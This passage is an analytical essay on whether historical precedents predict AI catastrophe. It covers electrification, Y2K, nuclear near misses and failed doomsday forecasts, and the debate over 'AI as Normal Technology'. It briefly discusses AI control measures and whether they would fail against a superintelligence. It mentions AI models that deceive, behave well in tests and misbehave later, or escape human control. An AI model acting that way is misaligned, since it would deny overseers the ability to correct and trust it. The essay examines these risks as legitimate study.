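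The history of industrial Britain supports Jedlička's view that people would resist. Luddites smashed machines, Chartists collected millions of signatures for the right to vote, and trade unions organised strikes. The Luddites failed, partly because the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Unions did better over the long run, but a strike works only when an employer needs the strikers. Resistance to AI would therefore be most likely to succeed while AI could do only part of the work, when the danger might still seem remote to most people.

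### Extinction, severe harm or neither

The Industrial Revolution provides almost no evidence for human extinction. The world's population grew in every decade of the transition, including those of the world wars, and the machines had no goals of their own. A steam engine could explode or put a weaver out of work, but it could not resist being shut down. Because the machines lacked goals, the period is also weak evidence against extinction caused by misaligned AI.

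The case supports the fear of severe but survivable harm much better. It shows that a technology can make humanity richer while many people who live through the change gain little for decades and others lose their land or their lives. The British figures show this even if Harari is wrong about the world wars. They don't show how often it happens, and other countries don't provide independent cases, because they borrowed Britain's machines and could learn from its mistakes.

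Whether the harm from AI would also end depends on how much work is left for people. If plenty is left, the nineteenth century suggests a painful generation or two followed by higher wages and better laws. If AI can do all the work, people would have to rely on their property and their votes, which most British workers gained while their employers still needed them.

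## Electricity and the slow spread of new technologies

People had decades to adapt to steam power because it spread slowly. Those who expect AI to also spread slowly often cite electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, yet American industry gained little from it until the 1920s. If AI takes as long to change the economy, people should have time to notice its dangers and respond.

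### How factories adopted the electric motor

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows alongside them. Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

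At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some firms began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the change saved less than 1% of the total.

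The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move through the space the shafts had taken up. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Engineers therefore knew about the benefits some twenty years before they appeared in national statistics.

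The figures below come from Devine, except the 1919 share of electric power, which comes from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
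| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour worked rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital began to rise after falling for forty years.

### Why the gains took forty years

The economist Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when many of his colleagues wondered why computers had not done more for productivity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he compared the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Homes had also been slow to adopt electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the light bulb was invented.

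David argued that firms had to redesign their factories before electricity could do much for them. Owners lost money if they scrapped a sound building full of shafts and belts, so many waited. David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as regional power companies built large generating stations, and that the 1920s were a good time to invest in new factories.

Labour also became more expensive. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers more reason to train and keep workers. David and Wright think this change and electrification together caused the surge in productivity. A few lucky inventions can't explain the surge, because productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

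Only some of these causes apply to AI. A firm can start using a chatbot without waiting for a building to wear out, because its staff can use one online with the computers they already have. But it may still have to reorganise jobs, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The history of electricity is good evidence that such changes can delay the spread of a technology, but it does not show that they will always take forty years.

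### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

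They divide technological change into four stages, each with its own speed. The examples come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People begin to use the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
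| Adaptation | Organisations, habits and laws change | Extreme personalisation |

A technology can be invented quickly but spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

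Learning from experience also takes longer when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only hours because it could lose any number of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Even where safety matters less, many people try a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

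Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute human power mainly to accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI could be very capable and still have little power if people gave it none. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume it will gain power anyway, so they focus on making its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would remove one way for it to gain power.

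Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI with methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Audits check a system before and during its use. The cybersecurity rule of "least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, as they do on stock exchanges. Simpler, more reliable AIs can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, just as many factory workers now monitor machines instead of doing the work by hand.

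### From slow diffusion to doubts about catastrophe

These claims lead Narayanan and Kapoor to doubt that a catastrophe would be sudden, because they think that harm, like benefit, comes mainly from putting AI to use. If organisations hand over important tasks slowly, they will see an AI's faults while the stakes are still low. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that would seize the world's resources to make paperclips should likewise fail on small tasks first.

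History gives the most support to the claim that new technologies spread slowly, since electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to transform the economy. It also gives some support to the claim that governments can stop companies from competing at the expense of safety. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all cut corners on safety until regulation made doing so expensive.

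The claim about control has much weaker historical support. Nobody during electrification had to control a machine that might behave well in tests in order to misbehave later. Cybersecurity is a closer precedent because it deals with intelligent opponents, but so far these have mostly been human. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models already show some deception and regard it as an engineering problem. That view may be right, but the slow spread of the electric motor doesn't support it.

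They also acknowledge limits to their argument. They leave out military AI, and they don't claim to know what will follow the advanced but controllable AI they describe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

### Bold adopters and AI laboratories

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, co-wrote the scenario. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users of AI, not the most cautious, determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions.

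Narayanan and Kapoor think figures on how many people use AI mislead. They point out that a majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That share is a better measure of how far medicine depends on AI. Still, the AI Futures Project has identified a real difference from electricity, which is that workers can bring AI into their jobs without the owner's permission, as no factory worker in 1900 could with a dynamo.

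AI might also do much of the adapting itself. Engineers needed decades to learn how to arrange a factory around electric power, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could redesign a firm's procedures, write the software it lacks and help officials with the paperwork. The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning to act in the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years that self-driving cars needed may only reflect how inefficiently older AI learned. The group concedes that AI faces more barriers in factories and robotics than in office work.

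An AI company also does not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt its models. Its staff are skilled users of AI, few regulations slow them down, and they can use a new model for research at once. That research could produce a much better model, which could then speed up the next round of research. A dangerous system could therefore exist inside a laboratory before hospitals or banks had adopted even its predecessor, in which case slow diffusion would give the public little warning.

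The two sides also disagree about how long ordinary control methods will keep working. The AI Futures Project thinks they are valuable while AI is close to human level but will fail against a superintelligence, much as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Even spy agencies, which have excellent computer security, worry about whether their employees are loyal.

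The group also rejects the label "speculative", citing the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, some people saw exponential growth and expected the virus to spread around the world. Others thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. Those who waited for firmer evidence lost time to prepare. One example can't show how often such warnings come true, but it does show that uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing.

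Two other critics object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply that overlaps heavily with the AI Futures Project's, oliviahelens thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that even the AI Narayanan and Kapoor describe would force society to decide whether it is conscious and deserves rights. It describes such AI as a new human-like form of life, a kind people have not dealt with since the Neanderthals.

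### Clarifications and common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of these criticisms in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They do not expect AI capabilities to stop improving, but they argue that the main limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also wrote that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but hardly anyone may use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

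They also conceded that their economic argument and their safety argument are largely separate, so a reader can accept that AI will spread slowly without accepting that people can easily control it. And they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which their critics expect it to do.

In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from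 long experience in the world.

Everyone who signed the statement also accepted that researchers have not solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid, secret improvement of AI inside a company could be catastrophic. They still disagree, mainly about whether strong AGI is near and whether control would work without alignment.

Both sides expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast has already failed, at least in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view of diffusion, because a proof needs no factories, customers or permits. But it weakens any reassurance that depends on AI being unable to do original research for several more years.

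The AI Futures Project now wants to use policy to gain some of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from slow diffusion. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal, published in July, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### Early evidence on adoption and productivity

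Programming is a good test of the idea that new technologies spread slowly, because programmers took up AI early and can try a new tool without rebuilding anything. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cited in 2025, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has said AI writes 30% of the company's code. But Narayanan and Kapoor judged in the same year that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and apparently modest.

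Both accounts can be true, because writing code is only part of producing software. If coding takes up 40% of the work behind a release, even instant coding would let a team produce at most 67% more releases, because the other 60% of the work would still have to be done. Similarly, better electric motors changed little in early factories until owners reorganised their factories around them.

Faster work does not always benefit society. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September 2025 that rivals in law and scientific research compete so hard that productivity gains from AI feed an arms race. They also noted that OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the machinery maker John Deere use AI. AI companies would have less need to do this if AI could already remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

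Some important users have adopted AI faster. In a survey of government employees cited by the AI Futures Project, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The figure measures how often officials use AI, not how much they rely on its answers.

On balance these figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but they date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, both because neither side expected the AI of that time to transform the economy suddenly and because the AI Futures Project's main fear is about what happens inside AI companies.

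### Abrupt jumps and the atomic bomb

Some technological progress since the Industrial Revolution has been sudden. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. AI Impacts projected each trend forward from past progress and looked for events that put it far ahead of the projection. It found ten clear cases in which a single event brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

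Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example of a sudden technological jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 they were 5 million times as powerful (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that the first jump equalled about 7,000 years of ordinary progress. Grace lists several possible reasons for it: physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on the project.

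Other jumps in capability had smaller effects. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed in 1858, could carry a short message far faster than any ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years. These cases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a new capability and its effects.

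AI Impacts chose many of the trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps, so the results overstate how common jumps are. Even so, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump each year, or roughly 1% per decade. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed no large jumps. These results make a sudden leap in any one measure of AI look unlikely, but the AI Futures Project expects smooth progress that becomes extremely fast, not a sudden leap. It compares this progress to Mount Everest, which has a continuous but very steep slope.

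People who compare AI with nuclear technology sometimes have in mind a different kind of jump from the increase in explosive power between TNT and the first atomic bombs. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's comparison is with a nuclear pile, an early reactor, which goes from almost inert to highly reactive as people add fissile material. He uses it to illustrate how an AI that improves itself might suddenly take off. The increase in explosive power is not evidence for such a takeoff.

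The atomic bomb shows that a technology can be extremely dangerous without spreading through the economy. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test, and no industry had to reorganise first. Eight decades later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but their arsenals could kill a large share of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nuclear power is the better comparison for civilian AI, because its accidents mostly harm the country that allows them and public opposition held it back in many places. The comparison is reasonable for an AI that runs a hospital's records or drives a truck, but it does not cover military AI, which they exclude, or a system that could do great damage from a single laboratory.

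## Feared technological disasters that did not happen

The nuclear war that people have feared since the late 1940s has not happened. Many other disasters that people expected have also not happened, and some sceptics conclude from this that alarm about AI deserves little weight.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a contagious fear that it will destroy society or the world. He pointed to the Pessimists Archive, which documents such alarms. He also recalled fears that outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s would cause mass unemployment, but wrote that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

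Andreessen concedes that many technologies have done harm and that a panic does not prove there is no danger. He also agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he argues that panic inflates reasonable concerns until people can no longer deal with them sensibly. He rules out killer AI on grounds unrelated to history, arguing that a computer program is not alive and so cannot want anything.

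A feared disaster can fail to happen because the danger never existed, because people removed it in time, or because they were lucky. What a past alarm implies about AI depends greatly on which of these explanations is true.

### Malthus and the famine forecasts

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that a population with enough food doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in each such period. His example was Britain, which he thought had about 7 million people.

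| Years from the start | Population if unchecked | People the harvest could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 25 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 50 | 28 million | 21 million |
| 75 | 56 million | 28 million |
| 100 | 112 million | 35 million |

Malthus expected the food supply to keep most people poor. He did not expect 77 million Britons to be without food a century later, because he thought hunger, disease and delayed marriage would hold the population down long before then. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, yet people were eating better by the end of the century because farmers had raised their yields and railways and steamships brought in cheap grain from abroad.

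The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, but food production grew faster than the population. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted high-yielding varieties that Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico.

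Malthus and Ehrlich both underestimated how much food people would learn to grow, and neither foresaw how far birth rates would fall. But neither feared a new technology, so their errors are poor evidence that people overreact to inventions. Those who expect society to solve the problems of AI can find encouragement in the human ingenuity that made both forecasts wrong, but those who fear AI can reply that Malthus erred by assuming technology would improve slowly.

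Some warnings about food were more useful. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told a British audience that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber found a practical way to do it in 1909, and the resulting fertiliser now helps feed about half of humanity. The shortage never came, but Crookes had correctly described the problem and the remedy.

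The alarm about AI could be mistaken, as Ehrlich's was. It would be mistaken if Andreessen were right that software cannot have goals, or if AI stopped improving well short of superintelligence. Ehrlich's error about wheat has no bearing on whether either of these is true.

### The Year 2000 computer fault

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1960 would correctly get 39 in 1999 (99 − 60), but −60 in 2000 (0 − 60). By the late 1990s such code was widespread, and many people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic systems would fail together on 1 January 2000.

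The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs and preparation, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate reported worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion. Little went wrong afterwards, though some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite worked less well for a time. The committee judged that the danger had been real and the spending necessary, but it was surprised that countries that had prepared less also had so little trouble.

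In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. None of these places suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small American firms that had not prepared.

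Defenders of the spending answered that these countries had fewer computers, or could copy American methods at the last minute. Quiggin finds the first reply absurd in Italy's case. He adds that if the usual account of the fault was right, countries with older machines should have suffered most. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, did not wait and copy the American methods too.

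He also argues that the evidence was available beforehand. Gartner, a consultancy that had helped to spread the alarm, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999 and 65% in 2000, which meant a little under twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by his reasoning the best forecast for 2000 was also none. This is slightly hasty, because many organisations had already repaired their most important systems by then. But estimates of the danger were also falling for other reasons. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, and by the end of the year they expected 0.001%, or ten in every million.

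The fault was real, since over 70% of companies surveyed had encountered it before the new year. Leaving bank and payroll software alone would have been reckless, but Italy's experience makes it hard to believe that all the spending was necessary. Slate noted in 2009 that nobody had properly investigated whether the money was well spent, so people, including the sceptical forecasters who cite the case against fears of AI, still disagree about what it shows.

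Quiggin would have preferred to "fix on failure" for most systems, repairing them only after they broke. That works when the damage is small and reversible, as with a wrong bill, and it would work for many faults in AI, but not for one that let an AI take permanent control. Programmers in the 1990s also knew exactly what the Y2K bug was, when it would occur and how to correct it, whereas researchers do not yet know how to make a superintelligence safe.

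The incentives around AI also differ from those around the Year 2000 bug. Quiggin points out that a manager who recommended doing less about the bug risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the spending when nothing did. This pushed organisations towards too much caution. An AI company that delays a product for safety may lose customers to rivals, which pushes it towards too little.

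### Nuclear near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shining searchlights and firing their guns. According to accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was still on the tower, saw the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

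The story depends on men who did not witness the exchange. Arkhipov, who did, is known to have spoken about it in public only once, in 1997. He said the captain could have dived and used his weapons, but Arkhipov did not mention an order to prepare a nuclear weapon.

The second famous incident took place on the night of 25 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at a Soviet early-warning centre. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the satellite system reported the launch of five nuclear missiles by the United States. Petrov's instructions were to pass the warning on at once, since Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not detect their trails. He reported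 a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for missiles.

Lewis and colleagues describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone came close to using nuclear weapons, and conclude that the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, disagrees. He examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, so few of these events came close to war.

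The outcome alone can't settle this disagreement. If each of the 13 incidents had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a nuclear attack, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95¹³, or about 51%. If each had a 1 in 4 chance, it would be only about 2%. The absence of nuclear war therefore makes it unlikely that every incident was a very close call, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 in 20 per incident or a much smaller one.

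Luck and care can also combine to prevent a disaster. Petrov judged the warning sensibly, but he was on duty that night partly by chance. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a superior might have reached the same conclusion, and nobody can know whether one would have.

The fact that nuclear war has not happened does not make the fear of it foolish, just as a driver who gets home safely after drinking has not shown that drunk driving is safe. The incidents also show that avoiding war can depend on a person having time to doubt a machine. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the American warning system to show 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles, and President Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from telling him when a third phone call revealed the mistake. If governments let AI make such decisions faster than people can follow, people would not have time to question a false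 alarm.

### Counting the alarms that came true

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the argument that AI will be safe because past predictions of disaster failed. He was responding to someone who had reasoned that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI would be safe too. Alexander could not see how one false alarm, or a list of them, could support that conclusion, since other warnings have proved correct.

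He considered several ways to rescue the argument. If the coffee story is meant to show only that alarms can be false, it refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster, and hardly anyone is. If it is meant to remind people of many similar panics, it helps only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol, which people also remember. If it is one small piece of evidence among many, its value depends on how the speaker found it. Picking a past alarm at random and finding it false would be slightly reassuring, but a false alarm that somebody went looking for shows only that at least one exists.

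A base rate for alarms about technology has to count the warnings that came true as well as the false alarms. If a list contains 50 false alarms, the share of all alarms that were justified could be about 9% or 50%, depending on whether 5 or 50 others came true. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs raised this problem in his notes on Andreessen's essay, asking whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why the Pessimists Archive left those people out. The physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson made such a prediction in 1925, when they warned that leaded petrol would poison the public. Companies kept selling it for decades, and the last country to allow it in ordinary cars stopped only in 2021.

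Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue in the same way. Russell, for example, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but they can also be right, as they were about perpetual motion machines.

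### Predictions of the end of humanity

Sceptics can answer Alexander by narrowing the reference class to predictions that humanity was about to end. Alarms about particular harms have a mixed record, but these predictions have all failed. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1910 some people feared that gas from the tail of Halley's comet would poison everyone on Earth. Andreessen places the fear of AI in this class when he compares those who hold it to an apocalyptic cult.

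This is a much better argument than the one about coffee, but it has limits. Suppose someone lists 200 such predictions, all of them false. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate a chance from a run of identical results, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. It gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of being true, or about 0.5%, which is a higher risk of a crash than most people would accept when boarding a plane.

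The rule also treats every prediction as equally well founded. Miller worked out his date from the Bible, so his failure is hardly relevant to an argument about how engineers train AI. A closer precedent is the physicist Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated how fast the burning air would lose heat and found that the fire could not spread, rather than dismissing the worry because earlier prophets of doom had been wrong. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

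The perfect record also does not extend to catastrophes that leave survivors, and an AI catastrophe could be one of these. In 1898 the banker Ivan Bloch argued that modern rifles and artillery would turn the next war between great powers into a long stalemate in the trenches, ending in hunger and revolution. Such a war began in 1914 and killed well over ten million people.

People can only find that past predictions of human extinction failed, because no one would be alive to record one that came true. The record would be the same whether humanity had never been in danger or had survived several serious risks by luck. This selection effect makes the record less reassuring than it looks.

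## Whether recent history is too narrow a base

The table sets the main precedents side by side. "The worried" are people who fear an AI catastrophe.

| Case | What changed | Who lost most | How fast | Did the losers make or control the new force? | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Modern humans spread into Europe and Asia | The Neanderthals | Thousands of years | No | Mostly the worried |
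| Large animals | Modern humans reached new continents | Most large mammals of Australia and the Americas | Thousands of years | No | The worried |
| Aztec and Inca empires | Spaniards and new diseases arrived | Both states and many of their people | 2 years in Mexico, 40 in Peru | No, though some native peoples joined the invaders | The worried |
| Farming | Farmers took over land | Many hunter-gatherers | Thousands of years | Mostly not | People who expect AI to speed up growth |
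| Industrial Revolution | Machines replaced muscle | Weavers, the urban poor, colonised peoples | Decades | Workers ran the machines but did not own them | Both sides |
| Electricity | Motors replaced steam engines | Few people | About 40 years | Largely | Sceptics |
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs became thousands of times as powerful | The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Three weeks from first test to first attack | No | Both sides |
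| Year 2000 fault | Old programs misread the date | Hardly anyone | On a date known in advance | Yes | Sceptics |

Losses were heaviest where the losers had little or no control over the new force. But eight hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and the cases where people had control all come from the last 250 years. People may have fared better in those cases because they controlled the technology, or because modern laws and markets protected them.

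AI has something in common with the precedents at both ends of the table. People build it, as they built electric motors, but people who worry about catastrophe expect it to escape human control and become more like a rival species. The choice of period therefore depends partly on the point already in dispute, which is whether people will keep control of AI.

### An economy that cannot keep growing

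Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), argues that most people extrapolate from too short a period. He compares two charts of the world economy based on the same data. The chart starting in 1950 is an almost straight line, which suggests that growth will continue at a similar pace. The chart starting in 5000 BC is jagged and steepens until it is nearly vertical. Growth of a few percent a year began only a couple of hundred years ago, though it feels normal now.

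The world economy can't keep growing at 2% a year indefinitely. In 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky therefore expects one of three outcomes: growth slows to a stop, it explodes until it reaches physical limits, or a disaster ends it. Explosive growth would reach those limits quickly, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month.

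This is a strong argument against assuming that present growth is permanent, but it doesn't show when growth will change. If present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next 75 would be just under 1%, and the result might be nothing worse than stagnation. To expect something dramatic this century, one has to believe either that the long acceleration will resume, a claim that depends on very poor ancient data, or that AI will cause a break independently of that acceleration.

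Karnofsky also notes that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery cover the years after 1500, although the chronology starts four million years ago. He concedes that such books may favour the recent past, a concern similar to Schmidhuber's about lists of milestones.

Someone who extrapolates only from recent history should still expect a great deal of change, even if humans stay in charge of it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the historian Ian Morris points out that another century of average growth, at 3.5% a year, would transform the world. The economy would be about 31 times as large, and Morris doubts that there are enough resources to produce 31 times as much of what people make now. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that the world had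 never changed as fast as in the last two centuries.

### Cowen's bubble and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people base their expectations on an even shorter period, their own lifetimes. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that nearly all living Americans have lived in relative physical safety and without truly radical technological change. He calls this a bubble "outside of history" and thinks AI will end it.

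Cowen finds recent change unusually mild, while Karnofsky finds recent growth unusually fast. They can both be right, because an economy can double every 35 years while daily life and political institutions adjust without much trouble. They agree that people who have known only such a period are badly prepared for the conditions that came before it, which may return.

Cowen concludes from this that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or Mao's Little Red Book. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe reject this view. Cowen also suspects that long debate makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is much easier to describe how a world might end than how a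 new one would work.

Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some, but he wants to go ahead with AI. He argues that the calm period will end anyway, so people should at least get some benefit from what replaces it. He also thinks AI could help with other existential risks, and that China might take the lead if America waited.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes the reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, not knowing what it would do would give people little reason to relax. The aliens might want to trade, study humanity, convert it to their religion or settle on Venus. Someone could list 100 such possibilities, including one in which the aliens kill everyone, and give each a 1% chance, but adding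 more possibilities would lower that figure without making anyone safer.

Alexander's reply shows that ignorance doesn't justify a low probability. Cowen never says how low he thinks the probability is, and Alexander points out that a "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, the latter being Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. But Alexander's rule that a statement nobody knows anything about should get 50% doesn't work either. Extinction, great prosperity and little change are mutually exclusive, so they can't each have a 50% chance.

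Alexander's reply is also less effective against Cowen's other argument, that standing still is not an option. He answers it mainly with a joke about how good American society is at "strangling innovation". If Cowen is right that nobody can stop AI, the size of the risk still matters, because it determines how much effort should go into making AI safe.

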